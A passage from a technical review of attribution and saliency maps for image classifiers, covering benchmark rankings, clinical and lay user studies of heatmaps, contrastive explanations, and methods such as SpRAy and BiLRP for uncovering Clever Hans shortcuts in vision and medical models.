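| IG along random directions | 0.149 / 0.082 | 0.240 / 0.169 | 0.165 / 0.106 | 0.214 / 0.062 |

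On photographs, the choice of test affects the results more than the choice of network. Grad-CAM has the best insertion score of all 11 methods on ResNet-50 and the worst deletion score. The two tests' rankings of the methods on that network are nearly unrelated, with a rank correlation of about −0.15. Integration along random directions, which Kowsar and colleagues included as a lower bound, beats Grad-CAM on deletion by a factor of two. This suggests that the deletion test favors maps that scatter specks over the picture, as its critics feared.

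On ImageNet, insertion rankings are fairly consistent across architectures, with rank correlations of roughly 0.8 to 0.94 between pairs of networks. Deletion rankings are less consistent, at about 0.4 to 0.7. Kowsar and colleagues stress the differences between networks more than these figures warrant, though some are real. For instance, guided backpropagation gets exactly the same scores as the plain gradient on both transformers, because its modification applies only to ReLU units and these transformers use a smoother function instead. Kowsar and colleagues also attribute differences between ViT-Base and CLIP to training, saying that the two share an architecture, but the supplement lists patches of 16 pixels for one and 32 for the other.

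Rankings from photographs do not carry over to medical images. With ResNet-50, Grad-CAM ranks first on insertion for ImageNet but last on five of the ten medical datasets, including blood cells, tissue slides and breast ultrasound. For blood cells, the correlation with the ImageNet insertion ranking is about −0.13, and the random-direction control ranks second of 11. A third measure, which restores regions to a blurred picture and tracks the network's confidence, scores every method between 0.497 and 0.501 on blood cells, so it cannot separate them. Kowsar and colleagues advise checking a method on the network and the kind of image it will be used with, but for blood cells their measures would give a developer little basis for choosing.

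## Explaining a single prediction to a person

The most direct use of an attribution map is to show it to someone alongside the prediction it explains. Sundararajan and colleagues tried this in 2017 with a network that grades the severity of diabetic retinopathy (retinal damage caused by diabetes) from a photograph of the back of the eye.

### From photograph to decision

To explain one such grade, Sundararajan and colleagues computed integrated gradients (IG) with a black image as the baseline. They overlaid the attributions on a grey copy of the photograph, with positive ones in green and negative ones in red. A retina specialist can then compare the coloured spots with the visible lesions. The researchers expected specialists to use such maps to build trust in the network, settle borderline grades and get ideas for further tests.

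In their example, the attributions fell on a few small spots that matched the lesions they had marked by eye on the original photograph. The attributions were negative inside each lesion and positive along its rim, which led them to conclude that the network focuses on the lesion's boundary.

A doctor who sees red in the middle of a lesion could easily take it as evidence against disease, but it need not be. Suppose a network detects dark spots by subtracting the brightness of a spot's centre, $c$, from the brightness of its rim, $r$:

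$$F = r - c.$$

A lesion with $r = 0.6$ and $c = 0.2$ scores 0.4. With a black baseline, IG gives the rim 0.6 and the centre −0.2, the same pattern as in the retinal map. If the baseline is instead an evenly lit patch of healthy retina, with both brightnesses at 0.6, the rim gets 0 and the centre gets 0.4. The network detects the lesion by its dark centre in both cases, but the centre gets a negative attribution against the black baseline because it is brighter than black. The map alone doesn't show whether the retinal network works like this.

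A map that highlights the lesions in one photograph doesn't show that the grade is right, or that the network will find the lesions in the next eye. It also provides little evidence about other networks trained for the same task. *What drives AI diagnosis in diabetic retinopathy* describes Grad-CAM maps from 27 retinal models on 757 annotated photographs. Eleven models mainly highlighted the central part of the retina or the area beside it, ten highlighted broad regions, three highlighted the edges of the photograph, and three had no interpretable pattern. A single printed example could show almost any of these patterns, depending on the model and photograph chosen.

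Trials with many images and many readers are more informative, but they often mix three aims. A map might help a doctor make a better decision, help someone notice that the network is wrong, or help someone predict what the network will do. Success at one doesn't guarantee success at another. For example, if a map highlights a lesion the doctor had overlooked, the decision improves even if the doctor learns nothing about the network.

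### Deciding better

The best-known trial used the same kind of map as the 2017 example. In *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading* (Sayres, Taly and colleagues, 2019), ten ophthalmologists (five generalists, four retina specialists and one retina fellow) graded 1,796 retinal photographs from 1,612 patients with diabetes. They read each photograph either without help, with a chart of the network's scores for the five severity grades, or with the chart and an IG heatmap. Sayres and colleagues compared the doctors' grades with a reference standard that specialists had agreed on.

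The table gives the results for detecting moderate or worse disease. Sensitivity is the share of diseased eyes that the readers caught, and specificity is the share of the other eyes that they correctly cleared.

| Condition | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted | 79.4% | 96.6% |
| Grades only | 87.5% | 96.1% |
| Grades plus heatmap | 88.7% | 95.5% |

Assistance clearly helped, but most of the gain came from the grades. Adding the heatmap raised sensitivity by a further 1.2 points and lowered specificity by 0.6, both well within the trial's uncertainty. Even if both changes are real, they are a poor trade for screening. Modern Retina's *Image-reading accuracy Increases with deep-learning DR algorithms* (2019) reports that about 70% of the photographs showed no retinopathy, so at most 300 in every 1,000 could have shown moderate disease. The heatmap would therefore add at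 most four detections and at least four false alarms per 1,000 photographs.

The trial also recorded how often readers chose exactly the right grade out of five. Grades plus heatmaps improved this accuracy for patients with retinopathy but reduced it for patients without (P = 0.006). One plausible reason for the reduction is that a heatmap highlights parts of the image even when the eye is healthy, which may draw the reader's attention to harmless marks.

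Some evidence suggests that heatmaps help in harder cases. Taly, Joseph and colleagues (2019) report an earlier analysis, with nine readers and 1,804 images, in *Using a deep learning algorithm and integrated gradient explanation to assist grading*. On eyes with disease, the readers chose the right grade 47.5% of the time without help, 56.9% with the model's grades and 61.5% with grades and heatmaps, while the model alone was right 57.5% of the time. The margins of error were about 5.5 points, so the gain from adding heatmaps is suggestive at best. Heatmaps improved on grades alone when the eye was diseased and the model uncertain, when the photograph was poor, and when advanced disease came with features that doctors often miss, such as scars from laser treatment. In most cases, grades with heatmaps were no more effective than grades alone.

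Google's announcement of the trial shows how easily the benefits of showing doctors a model's grades can be confused with those of showing them heatmaps. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Diabetic Retinopathy Models*, Sayres and Krause (2018) introduce both as ways to make the model more transparent, then describe two patients, comparing unassisted doctors with doctors who saw only the grades. For the first patient, two of three unassisted doctors missed sight-threatening disease, while all three assisted doctors caught it. For the second, the model scored no disease highest but gave some weight to moderate disease, and all three assisted doctors correctly chose moderate. The second case is a good argument for showing doctors the full range of scores instead of just the top one, but neither comparison tests heatmaps.

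Heatmaps also take time to read. Assistance made the doctors more confident but slower at grading, although their grading time fell during the experiment, most sharply with heatmaps. Practice might therefore reduce some of the extra time.

More recently, Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, reported faster and more accurate screening for early retinopathy. Their model produces a map of the evidence for disease as part of its own calculation, so it needs no separate attribution method. The result is encouraging for maps as a screening aid, but we can't assume it applies to IG or Grad-CAM, which compute their maps after the prediction and may misrepresent the network.

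### Pointing to the right place

For a map to help a doctor find disease, it has to show where the disease is. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared how well radiologists and seven attribution methods do this: Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Eigen-CAM, IG, DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation and occlusion. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of findings on chest X-rays as the reference, and a separate group outlined them again as the human benchmark. Saporta and colleagues scored only findings that the network had correctly detected, so that classification errors would not count against the maps.

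They used two scores, intersection over union and hit rate. Intersection over union divides the area two outlines share by the total area they cover. If two outlines of 100 pixels each share 50, the score is 50/150, or 0.33. Hit rate is the fraction of cases in which the map's highest point falls inside the reference outline.

Grad-CAM on a DenseNet-121, a standard convolutional network, generally did best, but its overlap score averaged about a quarter below the radiologists' and its hit rate 29% below. The gap was largest for lung lesions, at 76% on overlap and 66% on hit rate. Grad-CAM's overlap scores were higher than the radiologists' for two findings, atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) and consolidation (lung filled with fluid or other material), but its hit rate wasn't significantly higher than theirs for any finding.

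Small and irregularly shaped findings were the hardest to locate, which is a problem because a doctor is more likely to need help finding a small lesion than an enlarged heart. Saporta and colleagues suspect that Grad-CAM's coarse grid is partly responsible. Its map has only 14 by 14 cells, which are stretched over an X-ray of about 2,000 by 2,000 pixels. Each cell covers a square roughly 143 pixels a side, so the map shows almost no detail within that area.

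Maps for an accurate network can still highlight the wrong place. The network detected support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.969 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance), yet the map's highest point landed on the device only 36% of the time. As with the goldfinch map, either the network or the attribution method may be at fault, and Saporta and colleagues stress that poor localisation alone cannot show which. They call it a "nightmare scenario" to reject a sound model because of a bad map.

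A misplaced highlight doesn't help a doctor looking for a lesion, though, whether the model or the attribution method is at fault. Localisation scores are therefore a fair test of whether a map shows people where to look, even though the box tests showed they are a poor test of faithfulness.

Saporta and colleagues also found that the maps overlapped better with the reference when the network was more confident, and suggested that maps may be safer to use for confident positive predictions. But in the retinal trial, the maps helped most when the model was uncertain about a diseased eye. These findings are compatible, since a doctor least needs a map when the network is confident and the disease is obvious. However, they don't give hospitals a simple rule for when to show the map.

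### Noticing that the model is wrong

Developers often present heatmaps as a safeguard, on the theory that a person will notice when the network relies on the wrong part of the image. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) tested this with 320 members of the public in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*. Each participant saw a photograph with the network's label and confidence, and decided whether the label was right. Some also saw a heatmap from Grad-CAM or extremal perturbation, which searches for a limited set of pixels that maximises the class score. Others saw the three training photographs of the predicted class whose representations in the network were most similar to that of the photograph being judged.

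Another group saw a heatmap from a program that finds the most eye-catching object in a photograph. This program did not use the classifier, so its heatmap could not explain the classifier's decision. The table shows the average percentage of correct judgements on everyday ImageNet photographs and on photographs of dog breeds.

| What people saw besides label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
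|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Eye-catching object | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three similar training photographs | 76.1 | 57.2 |

On ImageNet, the three kinds of heatmap did not differ significantly, so the heatmap that ignored the network was about as useful as the ones meant to explain it. On dog breeds, extremal perturbation and the similar photographs made people significantly less accurate. Every dog-breed group also scored below the roughly 67% that a participant would have got by rejecting every label, because the network had mislabelled two-thirds of the photographs in the pool. Half of those mislabelled photographs were adversarial examples, altered to fool the network.

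Heatmaps appear more helpful when the photographs occur in their natural proportions, with no adversarial examples. Nguyen and colleagues estimated that on ImageNet the network alone, with its labels accepted or rejected by a confidence threshold, would be right 80.8% of the time. People who saw its confidence reached 84.8%, and people who also saw heatmaps reached up to 88.8%. But this improvement too includes the heatmaps that didn't depend on the network. Part of the benefit may come from directing people's eyes to the object, which they can then identify themselves. With dog breeds, which most people can't identify, people who saw the confidence, with or without a heatmap, did worse on average than the network alone.

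*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) removed this help from prior knowledge by hiding the class names and using bird species that most people don't know, in addition to ImageNet photographs. The study tested four methods with nearly 1,000 participants: Grad-CAM; BagNet, a model that adds up evidence from small patches; and two models that compare parts of an image with stored examples. When participants saw one prediction with its explanation, they found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. When they saw four predictions with explanations and had to pick the correct one, they were right about 40% of the time, against 25% for guessing.

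The explanations therefore carried some information about which prediction was correct, but they could also persuade people that a wrong prediction was right. Participants still preferred a model with explanations, and would switch to one without them only if it were 6.2 to 10.9 percentage points more accurate. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that people are unreliable when they rate vague qualities on fine scales, and that *HIVE* withheld information that the example-based models use to classify an image. These are reasonable objections to how *HIVE* treats those models, but they don't explain why people also struggle with heatmaps.

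Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested the safeguard without human readers in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* They trained two networks on chest X-rays from one American hospital and tested them there, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network made 303,768 decisions about whether a particular finding was present. Between 47% and 66% of its positive calls were wrong, depending on the network and the site, so there were many errors for a warning signal to catch.

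Chapagai and colleagues tested whether a positive call was more likely to be correct when the attribution map concentrated on the chest. They divided the share of attribution inside the chest region by the share of the image that the region covers. If 80% of the attribution falls in a region covering half the image, this "enrichment" is 1.6, while an even spread gives 1. They calculated how often a correct positive call had a higher enrichment than a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. For the convolutional network, the result was 0.48 at the original hospital, 0.49 at Stanford and 0.62 in Hanoi. The network's margin, or how far its score lay above the threshold for a positive call, did better at all three, with 0.65, 0.61 and 0.69.

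Combining confidence with map concentration didn't help. At the original hospital, more concentrated maps went with slightly more errors after adjusting for confidence, so the combined detector treated concentration as a sign of error. In Hanoi, more concentrated maps went with fewer errors, and the transferred detector did worse than confidence alone. Refitting it with labels from Hanoi didn't clearly improve its detection of wrong positive calls. Keeping the half of the Hanoi calls with the largest margins reduced the share of false ones from 57% to 42%, while keeping the half with the highest enrichment reduced it only to 50%.

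A radiologist could also notice when the map highlights the wrong part of a lung, not just whether the colour lies on the chest. But treating every misplaced peak as a warning would cause too many false alarms. Among findings that the convolutional network correctly detected at Stanford, the map's peak fell outside the radiologists' outline 31% of the time.

The model's confidence is therefore the better starting point for noticing errors, and it requires no extra computation. These studies concern errors on single images, in ordinary use or under adversarial attack. A fault that recurs across many images is easier for a developer to find, and experiments with deliberately faulty models test whether people can spot one.

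### Predicting what the model will do

A person who understands a network should be able to predict its output for a new image. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested this in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* with 1,150 participants in three scenarios. Participants first studied example images with the model's predictions and explanations. They then predicted the model's output for new images without seeing any explanation, so they had to rely on something general they had learned about the model.

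The maps helped much more in some scenarios than in others. Grad-CAM improved people's predictions for one of the three classifiers but not for the other two. Mathematical measures of faithfulness did not predict which methods would help people. Colin and colleagues conclude that refining attribution scores isn't enough and that people need other kinds of information as well.

In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) examined the connection between people and measures more closely. They analysed responses from 166 graduates in information and communication technology, each of whom saw maps from only one method (Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation or LIME). For each of 12 ImageNet classes, participants studied three photographs with their maps, estimated what share of the class's images the network classifies correctly, and predicted whether it would be right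 on each of six more photographs.

| Measure | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in estimated accuracy (percentage points) | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions about new photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Satisfaction, out of 5 | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.901 | 0.850 | 0.874 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |

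Grad-CAM led to the best estimates of accuracy, but guided backpropagation did best on four of the seven mathematical measures that Kares and colleagues computed. As in the larger benchmark, Grad-CAM scored better on insertion and guided backpropagation scored better on deletion. Satisfaction and trust didn't differ significantly between the groups, so ratings of either would not have shown which map helped people most.

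Kares and colleagues then checked whether participants estimated accuracy better for classes whose maps scored better on a measure. They tested 21 combinations of map and measure and found 12 significant associations, but in seven of these, better scores went with worse estimates. For both Grad-CAM and LIME, for example, more stable maps went with worse estimates. The P values overstate the strength of these associations, because everyone saw the same 12 classes. Each association therefore depends on only 12 sets of maps, and the statistical model allowed for differences between participants but not between classes. The result is a good reason to test maps with people rather than rely on a mathematical score, but it is weak evidence that any particular score is misleading.

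The study also had no group without maps, so it can rank the three methods but can't show that any of them helped. The network, a ResNet-50, classifies roughly three-quarters of ImageNet photographs correctly, so unless the chosen photographs were unusually hard, someone who predicted "correct" every time would have been wrong less often than the Grad-CAM group.

People can learn something about how a model behaves from attribution maps, as Colin and colleagues found in some scenarios, but there is no reliable way yet to predict which maps will help with which model.

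### Does it depend on the task and the user?

Defenders of attribution maps reply that results averaged over unsuitable tasks and inexperienced users are weak evidence about how useful a map is to an experienced user on a suitable task. Two studies support the point about tasks. Colin and colleagues found the same methods useful in one scenario but not in another, and in Nguyen and colleagues' study heatmaps seemed to help with everyday objects but not with dog breeds. A test such as *HIVE*, which deliberately prevents people from using what they know, can't show how an ophthalmologist would use a map of a retina.

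Expertise affected the results of the retinal trial. Chief Healthcare Executive's *Google Finds that AI Can Improve Ophthalmologist's Accuracy* gives the unassisted accuracy as 46.3% for general ophthalmologists and 62.3% for retina specialists, against 57.9% for the algorithm. With assistance, the generalists matched the algorithm, while the specialists did better than the algorithm alone, presumably because they knew enough to reject some of its mistakes. But Modern Retina describes the same pattern for both groups when they saw only the predicted grades, so the specialists' success can't be credited to the maps.

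Nguyen and colleagues also tested 11 AI experts, who did significantly better with three similar training photographs than with Grad-CAM. But this was a small group judging ordinary photographs, and a radiologist reading an X-ray has a different kind of knowledge. A proper test of the defenders' claim would give specialists the same predictions with a real map, with no map, and with a map that highlights likely lesions but ignores the network. If the last worked as well as the real map, the doctors would be benefiting from a lesion detector, and a program trained to outline lesions would probably help them more than an explanation of the classifier.

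## Locating the cause of an error from attributions

A developer who already knows that a prediction is wrong has an easier task than the people in these trials, who first had to notice the error. The developer only has to find what in the image caused it. If a network classifies a husky as a wolf, the "wolf" score was higher than the "husky" score, so the developer needs to explain the difference between the two. An attribution map for "wolf" alone doesn't isolate that difference, because it shows everything that raised the "wolf" score, including features such as fur and pointed ears that can raise the "husky" score just as much.

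### Subtracting one class from another

Take a constructed example in which both classes have a logit of 1.0 at the baseline. On the photograph, the wrong class scores 5.0 and the right class 4.2. Adding up the integrated gradients (IG) attributions over the animal and over the background gives these totals:

| Logit explained | Animal | Background | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong class | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4.0 |
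| Right class | 3.0 | 0.2 | 3.2 |
| Wrong minus right | −0.5 | +1.3 | 0.8 |

The background caused the error. It contributes 1.3 more to the wrong class than to the right one, while the animal contributes 0.5 more to the right class. A developer who looked only at the map for the wrong class would suspect that the network had misread the animal's shape or markings, because that map attributes most of the score to the animal. If each region's contribution stays the same when the other region changes, resetting the background to the baseline corrects the error, with 4.0 for the right class and 3.5 for the wrong one. Resetting the animal instead leaves the wrong class ahead, by 2.5 to 1.2.

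Two of Sundararajan and colleagues' axioms justify the subtraction. Linearity means that subtracting one logit's attributions from the other's gives the attributions for the difference between the two logits. Completeness means that these attributions add up to the increase in the wrong class's lead from the baseline to the photograph, here 0.8. If the wrong class were already ahead at the baseline, the attributions would not account for that part of its lead.

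The attribution map also has to change with the chosen class. Sixt and colleagues found that some versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) give nearly the same map for a cat and a dog. Subtracting one such map from the other leaves almost nothing to interpret. *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) adapts Grad-CAM to compare classes by feeding it gradients that represent the question "Why P, rather than Q?"

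A map computed from a class's probability already contains a contrast, because the probability depends on the scores of all the classes. For class $t$ with logit $y_t$ and probability $p_t$, the gradient is

$$\nabla p_t = p_t(1-p_t)\left(\nabla y_t - \sum_{s \neq t} \alpha_s \nabla y_s\right),$$

where $\alpha_s$ is class $s$'s share of the probability that $t$ leaves over. This compares the class with all its rivals at once, giving the most weight to the most probable ones. With a single serious rival, the expression in brackets is close to the gradient of the simple difference. With several, a developer who wants to know why the network missed one particular class should subtract that class's logit.

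Wang and Wang proposed these weighted contrasts in 2022, and Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) repeated their experiments in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*. They used a VGG-16 network that distinguishes bird species, and kept only photographs on which the second most probable species had a probability above 0.1. On average, the second species had 28.8% of the combined probability of the top two. Blurring everything except the regions with positive attribution for the second species raised this share to 46.1% with ordinary Grad-CAM maps and to 75.9% with contrastive ones, enough to overturn the typical decision.

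This test favours contrastive maps because it measures the ratio they are designed to explain, but that ratio also determines which of the two species the network picks. The ordinary maps for the two species differed mostly in intensity, while the contrastive maps were almost complementary. Eriksson and colleagues could not reproduce the appearance of the original heatmaps and found an error in a published equation, but they did reproduce the numerical results. On one photograph, the contrastive map for the top species concentrated on a few spots in the background, so they suspected that the network was using something other than the bird.

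### What the highlighted region contains

A contrastive map shows where the decisive evidence lies but not what the network recognises there. Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, therefore attribute the difference between two logits to visual patterns, which they call concepts. For each class, they factorise the activity in a ResNet-50's penultimate layer into ten recurring patterns with non-negative weights. They then run IG on the ten weights, starting from zero, with this logit difference as the output.

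For example, the network often confuses beagles and English foxhounds. One of the ten beagle concepts matters a great deal for recognising beagles in general but does little to separate them from foxhounds. Another comes from photographs of beagles but is evidence for the foxhound. A developer with an ordinary list of important beagle concepts could easily take this second concept as evidence for "beagle".

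Splitting each concept's contribution into its effects on the two logits helps explain why the network confuses the two classes. Several concepts raise both logits by large amounts, so most of their effect cancels in the difference between the logits. When the beagle is compared with the Rhodesian ridgeback, which the network confuses with it less often, more of the same concepts clearly shift the difference towards the beagle.

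Across 202 pairs of classes, removing the two concepts that ranked highest by contrastive importance changed the margin between the logits more than removing two random ones. The advantage of contrastive ranking over ordinary importance ranking was clearest for concepts that favour the rival class. Visser and colleagues advise caution about the size of the scores, because the ten concepts only approximately reproduce the layer's activity. The direction and order of the scores were more reliable.

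### From one image to a dataset

A background that misleads the network in one photograph may be an accident, but if the same kind of background misleads it in hundreds, the network has probably learned a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no valid connection to the task. Researchers also call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions. Ordinary test accuracy often fails to reveal a shortcut because the test images usually contain it too. Attribution maps can reveal it, but looking through thousands of them is tedious.

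Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, introduced Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy, to sort the maps into groups. It works on one class at a time:

1. Compute an LRP map for every image of the class.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size. Lapuschkin and colleagues added up the attributions within each cell of a 20 by 20 grid, and got similar results with grids from 5 by 5 to 50 by 50.
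3. Build a similarity graph by linking each map to its $k$ most similar maps, with $k$ equal to the logarithm of the number of maps.
4. Use the eigenvalues of the graph to judge how many clusters it contains, and assign each map to one.
5. Look at the maps and photographs in each cluster to work out what they have in common.

The fourth step uses the graph Laplacian, the matrix $L = D - W$. The entry $W_{ij}$ is 1 if maps $i$ and $j$ are linked and 0 otherwise, and the diagonal matrix $D$ holds each map's number of links. The number of zero eigenvalues of $L$ equals the number of separate pieces in the graph.

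For example, suppose there are four maps, with links of weight 1 between the first and second and between the third and fourth. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, and the two zeros indicate two clusters. Real clusters usually overlap a little. Adding a link of weight 0.1 between the second and third maps changes the eigenvalues to 0, 0.095, 2 and about 2.1. Only one is now exactly zero, but the jump after the second, called the eigengap, still indicates two clusters. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a normalised Laplacian, which allows comparisons between classes with different numbers of images. A developer can therefore start with the classes whose maps separate most clearly.

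### Horses, tags and padding

Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to two models for PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs with 20 object classes. One was a deep network and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of model that passes a statistical summary of small image patches to a linear classifier. The two were almost equally good at finding horses, with average precisions of 81.6% and 80.5% respectively. A developer comparing their scores class by class would have investigated birds, dogs and sheep, where the gaps were much larger.

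SpRAy ranked "horse" first for the Fisher vector classifier and separated four strategies. One group of maps highlighted a horse and rider, and another highlighted hurdles and other signs of a riding competition. The other two groups highlighted a source tag, a line of text naming the website the picture came from, one in portrait photographs and the other in landscape photographs. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, usually at the bottom left. The deep network's horse maps formed a single cluster.

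The researchers had already found the tag by looking at individual maps, so this result showed that SpRAy could recover a known fault. They then edited images to test the tag's effect. Cutting the tag out of a horse photograph greatly lowered the Fisher vector classifier's score for "horse", and in one example the classifier no longer recognised the horse. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a sports car changed the prediction from "car" to "horse".

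The two edits rule out different explanations. Cutting out the tag left the deep network's prediction virtually unchanged, so the other model's drop was probably not just a reaction to an edited picture. Pasting the tag onto the car also produced evidence for a horse in an image without one. Together the edits make a much stronger case than the maps alone, but Lapuschkin and colleagues showed them on selected examples and did not measure how often the prediction changed across the dataset.

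In the deep network, one cluster of attribution maps for the class "aeroplane" highlighted bands at the top and bottom of the images. The developers had made photographs square by repeating the pixels along the edges, which for aeroplanes mostly added plain blue sky. The researchers had missed this pattern when they inspected maps from all 20 classes by hand.

They checked it by padding the same photographs in other ways. Every alternative lowered the average "aeroplane" score. Random noise, which looks least like a clear sky, lowered it most, and sky-blue padding lowered it much less than random plain colours. On photographs without aeroplanes, padding with a suitable plain colour raised the score, and raised it more when the bands were above and below the picture than at the sides. The network still relied mainly on the aeroplanes themselves, so the padding was a contributing cue that would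 matter most when other evidence was weak.

Pahde et al. (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, have since identified shortcuts in four medical datasets, using both vision transformers and convolutional networks. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, used SpRAy to label which images contained a shortcut, because several methods for correcting a model need such labels. SpRAy struggled when the shortcut was a complex feature and when very few images broke the link between shortcut and class, which are also the cases where a person would most want help.

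### Grouping by content instead of position

SpRAy compares maps cell by cell, so it groups highlights by position. It therefore split the source tag into two strategies, although the classifier was responding to the same text in both. A tag that could appear anywhere might be split across many clusters. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (Hinns and Martens, 2025) addresses this with Segment Attribution Tables, which group attributions by the name of the object or part they fall on.

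A segmentation model first outlines named parts of each image, such as "eyes", "mane" and "watermark". The method then averages the attributions over the pixels in each part, takes the absolute value and ranks the parts from highest to lowest. Averaging these ranks over many images shows which parts consistently rank high. Because the score is an average per pixel, a small watermark can outrank a whole animal that receives more attribution in total.

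Hinns and Martens tested the tables on horses and zebras from ImageNet. They put a watermark in a random corner of some zebra training images and trained a separate network for each proportion of watermarked images. They then computed LRP maps for test images that all had watermarks, and ranked 12 parts.

| Zebra training images with a watermark | Watermark's average rank | Place among the 12 parts |
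|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.50 | 11th |
| 10% | 9.74 | 12th |
| 15% | 4.98 | 2nd |
| 20% | 3.88 | 1st |
| 25% | 2.27 | 1st |
| 50% | 1.92 | 1st |

At 25%, accuracy on images with and without watermarks differed by only 3.6 percentage points, so the accuracy gap was a much weaker warning than the table. When every zebra training image had a watermark, the gap reached 50 points, because the network classified every image without one as a horse. The abrupt change between 10% and 15% shows that the method can miss a shortcut present in a tenth of a class's images, but it comes from one small task and shouldn't be read as a general threshold.

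The researchers also gave the method a large hint in this experiment by putting "watermark" on the list of parts to look for. A developer who doesn't suspect a watermark may leave it off the list, and the watermark's attributions will then count towards some other part or none. SpRAy could find the padding because it needs no such list. It is therefore better for finding an unexpected pattern, while the tables are better for measuring one that the developer already suspects.

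Researchers can also use segment tables to compare models. Hinns and Martens trained one network on photographs that nearly always showed each human activity in the same surroundings, such as climbing on rock walls, and another on a more varied set. For climbing, diving and fishing, the second network gave more weight to the person. But the person came first in only one of the six tables, so the extra variety reduced the reliance on surroundings without removing it.

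### Faults in the design of a model

An odd pattern of attributions can also reveal a fault in the network's design, which searching the training images would not uncover. Sundararajan and colleagues found one in a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target, such as an enzyme. The network, W1N2, receives a list of atoms and a list of atom pairs, with the bond type for each bonded pair. When they ran IG on it, several atoms in the same molecule received identical attributions despite having different neighbours.

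A chemist would expect an atom's contribution to depend on its neighbours. In propanol, for instance, the second carbon in the chain sits between two carbons, and the third sits between a carbon and an oxygen. Both have the same number of single bonds, but they react differently. Sundararajan and colleagues traced the identical attributions to the architecture, which did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms. All atoms of the same element with the same number of bonds of each type therefore contributed identically to the prediction.

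Atoms can correctly receive identical attributions if they are interchangeable, as the six carbons of benzene are. Here the identical attributions were suspicious because the atoms were chemically different. Examining the architecture confirmed the cause and gave firmer evidence than editing an input would have.

Design choices can also produce shortcuts in models that learn without labels. Many image classifiers are now built by adding a small task-specific classifier to such a model, which turns each picture into a list of numbers called a representation. A shortcut in the shared model can affect every classifier built on it. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, looked for shortcuts before choosing a task, by asking why the model gave two pictures similar representations.

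Their method, BiLRP, attributes the similarity of two representations to pairs of regions, one from each picture. Suppose the representation is a single number. In one X-ray the lungs contribute 1 to it and a text label contributes 3, while in another the lungs contribute 2 and the label 3. The similarity is the product of the totals, $4 \times 5 = 20$. The pair of labels contributes 9 of this, the pair of lungs only 2, and the mixed pairs the other 9. For a longer representation, BiLRP adds up such products over all its numbers.

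Kauffmann and colleagues trained a classifier on the representations of PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to medical images, to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Its accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6% overall but 75.2% on the more varied of the two data sources. On that source, it wrongly flagged 40% of the X-rays from patients without COVID-19, though this rate is uncertain because it is based on only 25 images. Using BiLRP, they found that PubMedCLIP's representations of pairs of COVID-19 X-rays were similar because of text printed on the images. This reliance on text is a plausible cause of the false alarms.

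Kauffmann and colleagues found related problems in models trained on everyday photographs. CLIP matched pictures of garbage trucks partly by a logo in the corner of the picture. On pictures of fish, CLIP, SimCLR and Barlow Twins focused on the people holding the fish. The researchers then measured the accuracy of classifiers built on each model, first on the original test pictures, then on truck pictures that all had an added logo and fish pictures that all contained people.

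| Model | Trucks | Trucks, logo on all | Fish | Fish, people in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Ordinary network trained with labels | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% |

The logo result is clearer than the fish result, because the researchers changed only one thing and only CLIP lost much accuracy. The fish comparison used a different selection of pictures, which may have been harder for other reasons. The ordinary network also lost 2 points on it, so only part of the other models' drop reflects their particular reliance on people in the pictures.

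Kauffmann and colleagues attribute the shortcuts more to the training methods than to the images. CLIP's training rewards attention to printed text, which is often a good clue to the caption. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to recognise different crops of the same picture, and a person in the middle of the picture is easy to recognise across crops. This would explain why models with the same basic architecture learned different shortcuts.

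*The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues, 2020) had likewise traced the faults of anomaly detectors, models that detect unusual inputs, to the structure of the models. The 2024 study gives an example from factory inspection. A simple detector called D2Neighbors flags a product as defective if its photograph differs too much from photographs of good products. The detector's pixel attributions mostly fell on the real defects, but some were spread over the background. To find out why, the researchers converted each image into frequencies and back before it reached the detector. This left the prediction unchanged but let them attribute it to coarse and fine detail separately. The stray attributions came mostly from very fine detail.

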